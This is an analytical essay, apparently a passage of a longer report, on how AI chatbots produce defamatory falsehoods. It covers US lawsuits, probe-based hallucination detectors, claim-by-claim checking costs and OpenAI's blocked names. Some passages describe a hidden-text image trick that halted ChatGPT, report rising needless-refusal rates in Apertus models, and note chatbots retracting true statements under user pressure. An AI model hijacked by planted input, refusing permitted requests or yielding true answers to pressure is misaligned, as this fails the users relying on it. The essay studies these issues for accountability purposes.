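Private individuals generally need to prove only negligence, so what a careful company would have checked could decide their cases. But Walters was a public figure, and both sides in Starbuck's case agreed to treat him as one for the motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny reports that the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, meaning he is a public figure only on certain matters. The rulings therefore offer little guidance on people like Holmen or Oduvald.

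Walters lost on negligence partly because he couldn't say what OpenAI should have done. A plaintiff could be more specific now, because software can find mistakes like the one in the Overviews about Keene, which cited a page that didn't contain the claim. When Xu and colleagues had a model compare claims in AI Overviews with the cited pages, people agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they rechecked. Their study doesn't show how well the method works on accusations of crime, or what it would cost to run on every search. Even so, a court could compare the method with what Google did.

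In Starbuck's case, a simpler check might have been enough. He alleges that the AI cited nonexistent sources, which software can often detect by trying to open the link or searching for the title. Adams noted that courts have accepted invented sources as evidence of actual malice.

If a large company introduced such checks, plaintiffs could cite them as evidence of what a careful company does. This would partly address Goldman's concern that OpenAI sets its own standard, as long as competitors had better checks than OpenAI.

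### What stricter liability could cost

There are good reasons not to make AI companies pay for every false statement. Cason warned that under Walters' theory of negligence, a company couldn't operate a model like ChatGPT at all. Many people find these tools useful despite the errors, and Riehl lost little more than an hour and a half to the error about Walters. According to a commentary from the American think tank AEI, the ruling also rewards AI companies for being open about their products' faults.

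Lawsuits are expensive even when the defendant wins. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side in a case where the plaintiff admitted he had lost nothing. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh discusses whether suits like Starbuck's could expose companies to many costly lawsuits. He also discusses why Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't protect AI-generated text. Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck.

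Liability could also make AI tools less willing to repeat true criticism. People can sue a company over a false accusation but can rarely sue it for leaving out a true one, so the company may find it safest to block both. In the Munich case, the law firm had issued a real warning about another company. If Google stopped its AI from mentioning scams altogether, people who searched for that company might not learn about it.

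True and false details can appear in the same sentence, as Keene's amended complaint shows. He alleges that an Overview on 28 September 2026 described a ten-year sentence for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". The ten years were correct, but Keene says he never faced a weapons charge. A filter that blocked everything about his criminal record would remove the false detail, but it would also remove what he is best known for.

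Some newer suits involve even finer distinctions. In June 2026 Volokh described claims that AI summaries had overstated the allegations in published documents, a common complaint against newspapers too. One concerns Sergii Grybniak, whom the SEC, the US financial regulator, charged with violating antifraud and registration rules. A court granted the SEC summary judgment on the registration charges. Software that only looked for Grybniak's name and the word "fraud" in the source would approve both "the SEC charged him with fraud" and "he committed fraud", though only the first is a fair summary of the charge.

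## A detector trained on names, dates and citations

Comparing an answer with web pages takes time and money. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper detector that does no searching. It uses the model's internal activity during writing to estimate how likely each name, date, number or citation is to be false.

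### Why entities and not whole claims

Obeso and colleagues call these items entities. They took the idea from HalluEntity, the set of GPT-3.5 biographies described earlier, and applied it to far more text.

An entity has a clear beginning and end. In "Maren Oduvald, born on 14 March 1961 in Tromsø", software can label the words "14 March 1961" and score them as soon as they appear. A whole claim, such as "She succeeded Haakstra as head of the Norland Ice Survey", is harder to handle because it isn't complete until the end of the sentence. A claim checker also usually rewrites it to make sense alone ("Maren Oduvald succeeded Pieter Haakstra as..."). The rewritten words no longer line up with the original ones, so software can't use them to label the original text.

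Obeso and colleagues also argue that most false claims contain an invented or misused entity. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), which tests a more complex detector, focuses on entities rather than claims for the same practical reasons.

### Labelling the training answers

The detector is trained on answers in which the false entities are already marked. To generate these answers, Obeso and colleagues started with 2,280 prompts from an existing set, LongFact, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, called LongFact++. Most ask about specialised topics in fields like medicine and history. Others ask for biographies, research summaries with references, or the background to famous American court cases. Each prompt ended with a request for as many specific details as possible, like names, numbers and dates. Asking for so much detail produces many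 errors to train on, so the error rate in these answers is a poor guide to how often models make mistakes in ordinary use.

Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Under its instructions, a real name in the wrong place counts as wrong. If Pieter Haakstra exists but never supervised Oduvald's thesis, his name should be labelled "Not Supported".

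This took about 45 seconds and $0.70 per answer. The main training set has about 22,000 long answers, so labelling it cost roughly $15,000.

### How the probe works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it calculates a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every one of its layers. A linear probe turns one of these lists into a probability:

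**p = σ(w·h + b)**

- **h** is the hidden state, taken from a layer about 95% of the way through the model.
- **w** is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The expression w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.
- **b** is a single number that shifts the total up or down.
- **σ** converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of 2 becomes 0.88.

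The result, p, is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a false entity. The model calculates h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Training adjusts w and b by comparing p with the labels. The error is −log p for a token in a false entity and −log(1 − p) for any other token, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors.

A difficulty is that a label often covers more words than the mistake does. If "born in 2002" has the wrong year, only the last digits are false, and a probe that had to give "born" a high score would learn to distrust an ordinary word. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two measures of error:

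**loss = (1 − ω) × token error + ω × peak error**

The token error covers every token in the answer, but tokens inside entities count ten times as much as the rest. The peak error covers only the highest-scoring token in each entity, so the probe learns to give at least one token in a false entity a high score and every token in a true entity a low score. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the focus from all the tokens to the highest-scoring one in each entity. When the probe is in use, an entity's score is also the highest score among its tokens.

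A second version adds adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model that are trained together with the probe. They improve detection but can damage the model's writing. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, adapters lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 71% to 63%. Adding a penalty for changing the model's word probabilities restored the score and hardly affected detection.

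### Results on long answers

The usual measure for such detectors is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots errors caught against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

These are the results for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. The middle column shows the share of false entities each method caught with a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones.

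| Method | AUC, long answers | Caught, long answers | AUC, trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning. Obeso and colleagues cut each long answer off just before an entity, had the model continue it ten times, and grouped the continuations that had the same meaning. The entropy is −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of continuations in group c. It is 0 if all ten continuations give Oduvald the same birthday, and about 2.3, the highest possible value, if each gives a different one.

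Semantic entropy needs no labels, but it takes a lot of compute, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the compute by training a probe to predict the entropy from the hidden state. Semantic entropy may do worse on long answers because there are often several true ways to continue them. For example, ten continuations of "Her awards include" could name ten awards that Oduvald really won.

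The size of the probe's advantage may depend on the test. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* covers models with up to 405 billion parameters. It found that a simple probe was only about as good as methods that need many samples, though the probe used up to 100 times less computation.

Asking the models directly worked poorly. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68. The hidden states evidently contain information about errors that doesn't appear in the models' replies.

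The probes did about equally well on dates, people, organisations and the other common types of entity in answers from Llama-3.1-8B, so there is no sign that wrong dates are harder to detect than wrong names. Obeso and colleagues published detection scores for each type but not how often each type was wrong, a comparison that most studies lack. Their labelled answers are public and include a type and a label for every entity, so someone else could do the count.

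### Stopping when the score is high

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to make models abstain. While a model answered questions from SimpleQA, software checked the probe's score for each token. If any score went above 0.5, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a reply such as "I don't know".

These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B per 100 questions, calculated from the published accuracy and attempt rates:

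| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the probe | 10 | 9 | 81 |

The probe prevented about 45 wrong answers but also blocked about 12 right ones, more than half of the right answers the model would have given. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. Obeso and colleagues nevertheless consider the loss of right answers too large for practical use.

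SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, which also makes the trade-off look better than it usually would be. On easier questions, the probe would have fewer errors to prevent and more right answers to lose.

### How reliable are the labels?

The probe learned from Claude's labels, and its test results measure agreement with them. Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in two main ways.

A person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

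For the other check, a model reworded passages from Wikipedia and inserted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. The labelling system found 729 of them (80.6%) and missed the rest because it never picked out the altered words to check. It also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. Facts from Wikipedia are unusually easy to verify, so the system may do worse on real answers.

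Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, of which 10 are false. At these rates, the result would be roughly this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false entities | 8 | 2 |
| 90 true entities | 14 | 76 |

The system flags 22 entities, but only 8 of them are false. It catches four errors in five, but a reader who checked every flag would find nothing wrong nearly two times out of three.

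Those rates are for the labelling system, which can search the web. For the probe with adapters, at the threshold used in the results table, the same calculation gives about 16 flags, 7 of them on false entities. "False" here means only that Claude labelled the entity false.

False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. If only 2 of the 100 entities were false, the probe would flag about 11, and only one or two of those would be real errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more errors.

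### When no evidence counts as false

Obeso and colleagues trained the probe to treat "Insufficient Information" the same as "Not Supported". If Oduvald really was born on 14 March 1961 but no website gives the date, that date would still get the label "hallucinated".

This fits the broad meaning of hallucination, and a warning beside an unverifiable birthday may well be useful. But readers can't tell from the warning whether a source contradicts the date or the search found nothing. The problem is worst for private individuals, because so little about them is online.

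Some later work using LongFact++ draws the line differently. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, count only "Not Supported" as hallucinated. Of the roughly 5 million entities they labelled in answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B, 22.9% were "Not Supported" and 11.6% "Insufficient Information". Under the older rule, the share of hallucinated entities would rise from 23% to about 35%, and a third of those would be details that the checker had not shown to be wrong. (Part of the 11.6% consists of entities on which two rounds of checking disagreed.)

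*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) also leaves out the unverifiable entities, but it judges whole answers. It counts an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its entities are "Not Supported". A typical answer has 13 or 14 entities, so a single false one would not be enough to count it as hallucinated, however damaging the error.

It is unclear how well the original probe would work on someone like Oduvald, because the biography prompts were about notable people and the researchers removed answers in which the model explicitly refused. The probe therefore had little chance to learn from answers about little-known people, for whom a false detail is hardest to check.

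### Real names in a false accusation

A probe for entities can miss a false claim in which every entity is real. In "Oduvald lost her post at the Norland Ice Survey for falsifying flood data", her name and employer are right, but the sentence connects them falsely. ChatGPT's false claim that Mark Walters had embezzled money from the Second Amendment Foundation has the same form.

Even a correct warning could leave the worst part of a false story untouched. In the story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a probe might have flagged the date given for his sons' deaths, December 2020. Removing the date would still have left the false claim that he murdered them.

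Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their labelling system partly compensates by sometimes marking a longer phrase, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". But half of the marked phrases have five tokens or fewer, and 90% have 13 or fewer, so the probe was trained on relatively few long phrases.

Another weakness involves details the model strongly associates with a person. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two open models complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Obama is closely linked to Chicago, where he worked, so a model might answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". For someone the model knows nothing about, it might pick a plausible city.

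To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as one based on an association. They then tested three probes on Llama 3 8B:

| Kind of error | AUC of the probes |
|---|---|
| Based on an association | 0.58–0.69 |
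| No strong association | 0.91–0.93 |

The probes detected guesses well but false associations poorly. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is using stored information, which it also does when it gets a fact right.

About 16% of Llama's errors were based on an association, but the share was roughly 29% for the most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and close to 1% for the least-viewed. This is fairly encouraging for people like Holmen, because a model that knows nothing about someone mostly guesses. It is less encouraging for people like James Keene, whose name often appears near that of the convicted man he informed on. However, the experiment used single short sentences and different probes, so the gap may be smaller for the entity probe on long answers.

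### What claim-by-claim checking costs

Checkers that look at whole claims can catch a false accusation even when both names in it are real. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into short statements, each with one piece of information, and checks whether a knowledge source supports each one. Its score is the share of statements that are supported.

The formula gives every statement the same weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025) states explicitly. A false claim that Oduvald falsified data would lower the score as much as a wrong birthday.

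SAFE, a later checker, works similarly but searches for evidence with Google. According to Obeso and colleagues, a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and calls to a model. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia search to save money and got similar verdicts. Wikipedia is probably enough for well-known subjects, but it wouldn't help with somebody who has no article there.

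Checking claims separately can miss an answer that merges two people with the same name, such as Oduvald the hydrologist and Oduvald the baker. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person, then requires a source about that person to support all of them.

The clearest cost comparison comes from Prasad and colleagues, who needed to grade a very large number of corrections while training a model. They estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000. Using probes cost about $3,800, roughly a ninetieth as much. The probes save money only after an initial expense, because a search-based grader first has to label the examples they learn from.

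### From warnings to corrections

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire also tried to correct errors rather than only warn about them. In their system, one probe finds the entities in an answer by Gemma-3-12B and another scores them. If a score reaches 0.7, the model has to keep, correct or retract the detail, and any correction or retraction goes into the answer before the model continues. The researchers also trained the model to do this better, using further probes to reward good corrections.

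The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The corrections themselves account for 13 percentage points of this. Another 35 points came from fewer errors in the text after a correction, and 10 came from the model making fewer errors after training. The answers became slightly less detailed, with about 59 entities each instead of 64.

The probe performed less well in use than in validation, where its AUC was 0.94. On new answers, 85% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 56% of the false entities. Of every 100 false entities, the probe missed 44. Of the 56 it caught, the model corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and mishandled 24.

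Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the training data and graded the final answers. Any consistent mistake it made would have affected both, so the real improvement could be smaller than 58%.

High scores also call for caution because some datasets put the right answer into the prompt. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a broader review that tested 22 detection methods, found this flaw in four of six common datasets. On one of them, comparing the wording of the answers reached an AUC of 0.98 without looking inside the model. On a dataset without this flaw, two methods that train probes on labelled examples still reached 0.91. But on another, with answers based on retrieved documents, every method was close to chance.

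*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports much better results on answers of that kind, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had only about 400 training examples for their document-based dataset, which may explain some of the difference.

*Grounding Probes* also offers a way to check models whose internal workings are secret. A second, open model processes the finished answer, and the probe uses that model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues had already found that a probe's AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when it was used on another model's answers. Outsiders could check a commercial chatbot this way, but they would have to run the second model, and the warning would come after the answer. The answers in *Grounding Probes* all came from models released in 2023, so it isn't clear how well the method works on newer ones.

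Developers can already add a token-by-token detector to their products. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* presents HaluGate, which looks for claims that contradict or go beyond the data a model received from a tool, such as a database. It could catch a model that reads "44 papers" in Oduvald's staff record and writes "47", but it couldn't check a birthday that the model supplies from memory, because there would be no tool data to compare it with.

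## Proposals to check some claims by default

Under verification by claim type, the software checks some kinds of claim more strictly than others, however confident the model seems. Rules set in advance determine which claims to search for and what to do when a search finds nothing. A detector only scores each name or date, so somebody still has to make both decisions.

### One answer, step by step

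Suppose that a user asks about Henrike Toldam, an invented official in the invented town of Ostervig, and the model drafts this answer:

> Henrike Toldam has been head of planning in Ostervig, a coastal town of 8,400 people, since 2016. She oversaw the renovation of its library, which cost €2.3 million. In 2021 a court fined her for taking money from a builder.

Before the user sees the draft, the software splits it into claims and labels each one by type and subject. The labels determine how strict the check is. The software then looks for a source and decides whether to keep, correct, hedge or drop each claim.

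| Claim | Type and subject | Check | What the search finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toldam is head of planning | relation, official | normal | the town's staff page agrees | keep |
| She has held the post since 2016 | date, official | normal | council minutes record her appointment in 2018 | correct |
| Ostervig has 8,400 people | quantity, town | normal | the census gives 8,412 | keep |
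| Ostervig is on the coast | background, town | none | no search | keep |
| She oversaw the library's renovation | relation, official | normal | the council minutes agree | keep |
| The renovation cost €2.3 million | quantity, building | normal | nothing | hedge |
| A court fined her for taking money from a builder | accusation, official | strict | a newspaper reports that the court fined the builder, and that Toldam had reported him | drop |

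"Accusation" is a new label. Under the scheme used for Maren Oduvald's biography, the last claim would be labeled a relation, like the claim that Toldam is head of planning, and would get the same check.

In a normal check, one reliable page is enough, and a claim with no source can stay if it is labelled as unsourced. A strict check requires a source that is clearly about the same person and supports the exact stage of the case, since a complaint, a charge and a conviction are different things. Without such a source, the whole sentence is removed. Removing only the year wouldn't help much, and neither would hedging, because "Toldam may have taken money from a builder" could hurt her nearly as much as the original.

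The user would then see this:

> Henrike Toldam has been head of planning in Ostervig, a coastal town of 8,400 people, since 2018. She oversaw the renovation of its library. The renovation may have cost €2.3 million, but a search found no source for that figure.

The procedure depends heavily on the labels. If the draft had said that Toldam "kept her post despite questions about a builder's invoices", the software might have labelled this as background and left it unchecked.

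### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile when

**chance of error × cost of error × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check**

The numbers below are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary as long as every cost uses the same ones. Each check costs 0.5.

| Claim | Chance of error | Cost of error | Chance of catching it | Benefit | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation against a person | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 40 | yes |
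| Routine figure | 0.1 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| Background | 0.05 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | no |

Checking the accusation has 50 times the benefit of checking the figure, even though the figure is twice as likely to be wrong. A developer who looked only at error rates would therefore check figures first.

The result for the figure is sensitive to the estimated harm of an error. If that harm is 5 instead of 10, the benefit falls to 0.4 and the check is no longer worthwhile. For the accusation, the harm would have to fall from 1,000 to below 12.5 before the check stopped being worthwhile. A developer can therefore be very unsure how to value a reputation and still know that accusations need checking, but needs a fairly good estimate of the harm a wrong figure does. A wrong dose of a medicine can do far more harm than a wrong population in a school essay, so a single "quantity" label is probably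 too broad.

The rule also ignores the true claims that a check wrongly removes. A fuller version subtracts them:

**p × C × d − (1 − p) × f × L > K**

- **p**, **C** and **d** are the three factors on the left of the simple rule, and **K** is the cost of the check.
- **f** is the chance that the check rejects a true claim.
- **L** is what the reader loses when that happens.

If the check rejects 10% of true claims, checking a routine figure is no longer worthwhile once the harm from losing a true one exceeds about 3.3. For an accusation, the threshold is much higher, at about 416, though the harm from losing evidence of a mayor's corruption just before an election might exceed it.

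The company pays for checking a claim and the user waits for it, but a false accusation mostly hurts the person it names. Volokh pointed out in Reason that users with little at stake have little reason to research further, even if the person defamed has a great deal at stake. A company that considered only its own costs would probably check too little.

One search can also help check several claims. Once the software has fetched the council minutes to find out when Toldam took office, it can check who oversaw the library with very little extra work. So it may make sense to decide what to check subject by subject rather than claim by claim.

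### Quotations and allegations

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) argued that a company might be negligent under American libel law if its software routinely produced damaging falsehoods and the company had left out a reasonable precaution. He compared this to a manufacturer selling a badly designed product.

One precaution would be to check that every quotation appears in the training data. Quotations are a good place to start because software can compare the words exactly. A similar check against web pages would have caught Perplexity's altered version of "savage pay cuts" in the 2025 news audit, but not ChatGPT's attribution of a minister's words to Ukraine's president, because those words were real.

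If checking proved infeasible, Volokh suggested, models could stop using quotation marks except in fiction, since readers take the marks to mean that the words are genuine. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, part of a draft of the article, he reported that in many of his own informal tests of early chatbots, most of the quotations were wrong. The assistants in the news audit, which could search the web, misquoted people far less often. Removing all quotation marks would now strip them from many accurate quotations to prevent a smaller number of false ones.

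Volokh also suggests that software look for statements that seem to allege misconduct and have the model automatically recheck them. When he asked ChatGPT for ten American law professors convicted of crimes, it named two, and said one of them had faced allegations of plagiarism but had not been convicted. Many users would not have asked for more about those allegations, but when Volokh did, ChatGPT apologised and said there were none.

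A single conversation is weak evidence that rechecking works. A chatbot may also withdraw a true statement when a user questions it, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will confirm it. But in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, answering twice helped GPT-5 when wrong answers lost points. An outside source would be a much better test of an accusation than a second answer from the same model.

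*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) considers broader design changes, such as systems that only quote their sources or don't answer when unsure.

### Blocking a claim or blocking a name

Volokh also proposed that AI companies block a false claim about a person once that person complains. His example in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* is R.R., a man about whom a chatbot had invented quotations and a federal prosecution. Once R.R. points this out, the company could verify his complaint with a news search and add the allegation to a table of statements that its software must not show. A filter would compare each answer with the table, so the company would not have to change the model itself.

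Such a filter would block some harmless mentions of R.R. and miss some reworded versions of the allegation. Volokh thinks the law should require only reasonable steps. People who evade the filter will probably know that the result is unreliable, and the main danger comes from those who simply look up a name. He would also not expect the company to investigate when a person disputes an accusation made by a credible source.

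The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) would make companies liable only if they fail to act after a specific notice. This keeps costs down because companies don't have to check a claim until someone complains. Judging by the defamation suits, though, a notice does little against accusations that the accused person never sees or that change each time.

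OpenAI went further than Volokh suggested, at least for some people, and blocked whole names. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect and attributes it to a hard-coded filter:

| Name | Who he is | Possible reason for the block |
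|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed misconduct |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal and a newspaper article about it |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | unknown; he says he never asked for it |
| David Faber | American news anchor | unknown |
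| Guido Scorza | Italian lawyer and data protection official | probably a request to delete his data, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* |

Hood threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. According to Ars Technica, his may have been the first blocked name. The filter applied to ChatGPT but not to the models OpenAI offers to software developers. It did not block the name "Mark Walters", even though Walters was suing the company at the time.

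A filter like this can't distinguish between people with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes a theatre professor in Manchester with the same name. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the name as an alias, and for years the professor had trouble with travel, payments and letters. He died in 2023, before anyone noticed the block. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the block was connected to his earlier trouble. It said a tool had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted that block within days.

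The filter also let outsiders interrupt ChatGPT. One engineer hid the name "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

Turley objected to being falsely accused and then "effectively erased". The block on his name caught every false claim that used it but also rejected every true one. The table of false statements that Volokh described would still have caught most of the false claims while rejecting far fewer true ones, although it needs software that can recognise the same accusation in different words.

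### Testing models on private people

Volokh noticed in 2023 that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed many kinds of harmful output but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* now advises companies to test what their models say about individuals.

*Apertus v1 Technical Report* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), from the Swiss universities and supercomputing centre behind the fully open Apertus models, lists two prompts for testing what a model says about named people. One asks what the model knows about a named person. The other is a trap that gives a named person a prominent position at a known institution and asks what lawsuits they are facing, as if there were some.

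The first version consistently refused to give information about private individuals, but did worse on names that resembled those of public figures. This fits research showing that familiar names can suppress a model's tendency to decline. The testers judged the risk low enough for release because nobody could have thought the resulting answers described a real person.

In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the next version of the model in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Results varied a lot between names and languages. The model declined to answer in the vast majority of cases. When it did answer, it added a disclaimer or wrote something that readers couldn't reasonably connect with a real person. It almost always rejected the idea that there was a lawsuit, except in Serbian. A strict check that worked only in widely spoken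 languages would leave out many of the people who most need it, since there may also be fewer reliable pages about them online.

Neither report gives the number of names or answers, so the results can't be turned into an error rate. The new models may also have declined partly because they often decline in general. On a set of prompts meant to reveal needless refusals, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after the first stage of its conversational training to 81.5% at the end, and the larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Models should refuse some of those prompts, so the report treats only the trend as meaningful. A fair test of questions about private people would include some that the model ought to answer, such as who currently heads a town's planning department.

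### What developers' rules require

Apertus also has a published charter, which requires the model to cite evidence whenever possible, separate facts from speculation, and say that an answer is unknown instead of guessing. The model should give the date of its data where relevant, which would help with figures that change, such as death tolls and populations. The charter applies these standards to all claims and doesn't require stricter checks for figures or accusations.

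In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the constitution's honesty standards, which include being calibrated about every kind of claim.

The constitution nevertheless contains a good argument for strict checks on accusations. Askell and Carlsmith accept that clear rules make most sense when errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict and evaluate what the model does. A false claim that a private individual committed a crime seems serious enough to justify such a rule, but a slightly wrong population figure doesn't.

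They also warn that training a model to follow such a narrow rule even where it doesn't help the user could teach the model to protect itself in general. They don't want a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" assistant. Separate software that checks the finished draft would avoid this problem because it doesn't change the model's training.

An older set of instructions for Claude, reproduced in a forum post titled *What is the Claude system message Anthropic uses?*, came closer to a rule for particular types of claim. If a user asked about a very obscure person, object or topic, the instructions required Claude to end its answer with a reminder that it might hallucinate. They defined obscure information as information unlikely to appear more than once or twice on the internet, which is close to the singletons in Kalai and Vempala's theory. The rule therefore covered the right subjects,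 but the reminder, like any general warning, didn't show which detail to doubt.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that determines whose instructions prevail when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. Any default check would need a place in such an order. A novelist should be able to switch off source notes in a story about an invented mayor, but a user who wants gossip about a neighbour probably shouldn't be able to switch off the check on accusations. OpenAI's planned rule on the young relatives of public figures depends on the type of claim and the person it concerns, but it is meant to protect their privacy.

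### Three rivals

Software could instead check everything, check only where the model is unsure, or check only where an error would do great harm. The rule's illustrative numbers allow a rough comparison. Suppose that of 100 claims, two are accusations, 30 are routine figures and 68 are background, and that the 20 claims the model is least sure of contain 60% of the errors in each category.

| Policy | Claims checked | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
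|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100 | 109.4 | 50 | 59.4 |
| Check where the model is unsure | 20 | 65.7 | 10 | 55.7 |
| Check where harm would be great (accusations) | 2 | 80 | 1 | 79 |
| Check by type (accusations and figures) | 32 | 104 | 16 | 88 |
| Check accusations and the six least certain figures | 8 | 94.4 | 4 | 90.4 |

The last row assumes that those six figures include 60% of the wrong ones.

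Checking everything prevents the most harm, but it spends 34 units on background claims to gain 5.4. If each check cost only 0.05, checking everything would have a net benefit of 104.4, against 102.4 for checking by type. The case for choosing by type therefore depends on checks remaining fairly expensive. A company that had already paid for a cheap detector could run it on every claim and keep the expensive searches for a few.

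Checking only the claims with high model uncertainty does worst here because it misses 40% of the false accusations. The real share could be higher or lower, and detectors are weakest on false associations like the probable mix-up in James Keene's case. Uncertainty is a more useful guide for routine figures, where missing a few errors does little harm.

Checking claims that could do great harm is a form of checking by type if the company lists the harmful types beforehand. It is a separate policy if software assesses the harm case by case. Case-by-case assessment could catch a mistake about a poisonous mushroom even if the claim fit no type on the list, but it would be harder for outsiders to test because nobody could say in advance which claims the software should check.

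All of these results come from invented numbers, and two accusations per 100 claims is far too many for most conversations. Without any accusations, checking by type would gain only 0.3 units per figure. No published trial seems to have compared checking by type with spending the same amount on checking all types equally.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and classified how organisations and others reportedly responded, from restrictions and lawsuits to denial. They did not establish whether these responses actually happened or reduced the harm.

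A useful trial would test both methods on the same answers with the same budget, and the answers would cover people as obscure as Toldam as well as famous ones. It would have to count the true claims each method removed, since a method could otherwise score better by deleting nearly everything.

### Objections

Chatbots usually show an answer while they are still writing it, so a search before each sentence would cause delays. But only the strict checks need to happen before the user sees the claim. Software could show the sentence about the library at once and add a note later, while holding back the sentence about the fine until it is checked. Most answers contain no accusation and would start as quickly as before.

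A strict check on accusations can also remove reports of real corruption, and officials with something to hide have more to gain from it than Toldam does. The procedure limits this risk by allowing accusations that have a source, such as a reputable newspaper's report of a mayor's conviction. The risk is greater with notices, because a politician's lawyer can complain about a true statement as easily as a false one. Volokh's version requires the company to confirm that the quotation or prosecution doesn't exist before it blocks anything. Companies could also publish how many true accusations their checks remove in tests.

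In Reason, Volokh himself warns that unpredictable liability could push companies to restrict their models too much, and that judges and juries would have to assess complicated technical claims about which designs are feasible. He also sets out an argument for excluding damage to reputation from this kind of liability altogether. That argument may be stronger against demands that go beyond checking quotations and links.

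**False trust.** Readers who see a source beside the date of Toldam's appointment may assume that somebody has checked the other claims too. *Time* partly addressed this problem by putting green dots over unverified words. A chatbot could use different marks for claims with a source, claims for which it searched but found no source, and claims it never checked. But three kinds of mark in every paragraph would be tiresome, and readers might soon ignore them.

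**Little evidence about private people.** A search that finds nothing about Toldam's fine doesn't prove that no court fined her. But dropping the accusation is still safer, because stating a false one would do more harm than omitting a true one. Her date of birth is a harder case, because a thorough search for it would intrude on her privacy. For a private individual, it may be better to check such a detail only against pages the system has already fetched, and to leave it out if they don't confirm it.

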